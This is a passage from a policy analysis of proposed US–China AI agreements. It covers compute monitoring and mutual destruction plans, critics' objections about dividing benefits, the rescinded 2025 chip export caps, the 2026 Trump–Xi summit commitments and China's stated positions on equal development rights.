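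Checking compliance would be fairly cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Monitoring would also give governments access to a great deal of private activity. The plan would exempt some customer use from record-keeping, but according to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the full exemption would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide.

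### Whether the plans assume the bargain

The same critique argues that Plan A is incomplete because it explains how each government can see and destroy the other's compute but not how they would settle a dispute. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe and American regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. Without an agreed way to settle such disputes, a government might reasonably hesitate to put its data centres where a rival could destroy them.

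One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. Even without one, they think openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present race. In the interview, Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which staff from two governments that distrusted each other coordinated constantly rather than just signing an agreement.

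The critic was not persuaded, partly because the power to destroy compute could serve other purposes. If the American economy came to depend more on AI than China's did, China might gain from destroying both countries' data centres. There is also no instrument that can detect a dangerous advance in AI as reliably as radar detects a missile launch, so each side might suspect the other of inventing a pretext. This is a serious objection to mutually assured compute destruction, but it applies much less to a chip quota that relies on inspection and lets each country keep its chips at home.

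Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the real obstacle is how to divide the benefits. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspection cannot solve this if no division is acceptable to both. Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and the Chinese government would have to tolerate independent audits of facilities with military links.

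Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 percent, and that they see a 48 percent chance of an agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk of extinction.

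Friedman thinks that expectation is mistaken, because Chinese leaders might fully understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. Even so, a greater fear of catastrophe would widen the range of acceptable divisions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a weaker state prefers a joint pause to racing once it considers a catastrophe bad enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much fear would change what the two governments would accept, and nobody has good evidence on that.

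China's view of its own prospects also matters. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead in models at about eight months and lists many fields in which China is ahead, including batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity generation. A government with those strengths might not think it needs a treaty. The planner replied that the side falling behind always has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States would become keener if China caught up.

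Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as states notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited inspection of declared civilian data centres, and relaxing export controls if China meets agreed conditions. MIRI also proposes reaching its agreement in stages. Neither approach settles what share each country would get, but inspecting some data centres would give negotiators better figures to work with.

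### The country caps of January 2025

The closest precedent for national chip ceilings is the American AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in its last week. It placed no ceiling on exports to 18 close allies and kept blocking almost all exports to China and other embargoed countries. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027 (a total processing performance of about 790 million). Countries that signed agreements with Washington could double that limit, and some approved companies had separate allowances. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

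A country limited to 50,000 H100s would have needed about 19 months to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. The basic allocation ignored population and economic output, so India got the same number of chips as Iceland. Much of the resentment came from sorting countries by how close their relations with the United States were.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies, hold back innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The reversal shows how hard it is to defend a division that the recipients had no part in negotiating and the chip sellers opposed. Because the caps never took effect, they provide no evidence about smuggling or compliance.

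### What the two governments have discussed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The meeting produced no binding agreement on AI, and the US Trade Representative said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave American regulation as it was, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

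Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't settle on a definition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that will work.

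These commitments concern how the two countries use AI and communicate about it. They do not limit training compute or chips, and the United States tightened its chip export controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. The dialogue could still be useful preparation. IFP recommends that American officials use it to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them.

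Official Chinese statements suggest that a freeze would be hard for China to accept. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions on the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Both statements were objections to American export controls, not to a negotiated quota, but the same objection could be made to a treaty that limited China to a ninth of America's chips.

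China has been more explicit about nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration pressed it in 2020 to join arms control talks with Russia, Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, replied that China would happily take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He did not expect that to happen, and the remark was partly a refusal. The same position on chips would mean rejecting a freeze at 9 to 1 and accepting equal ceilings at China's present level.
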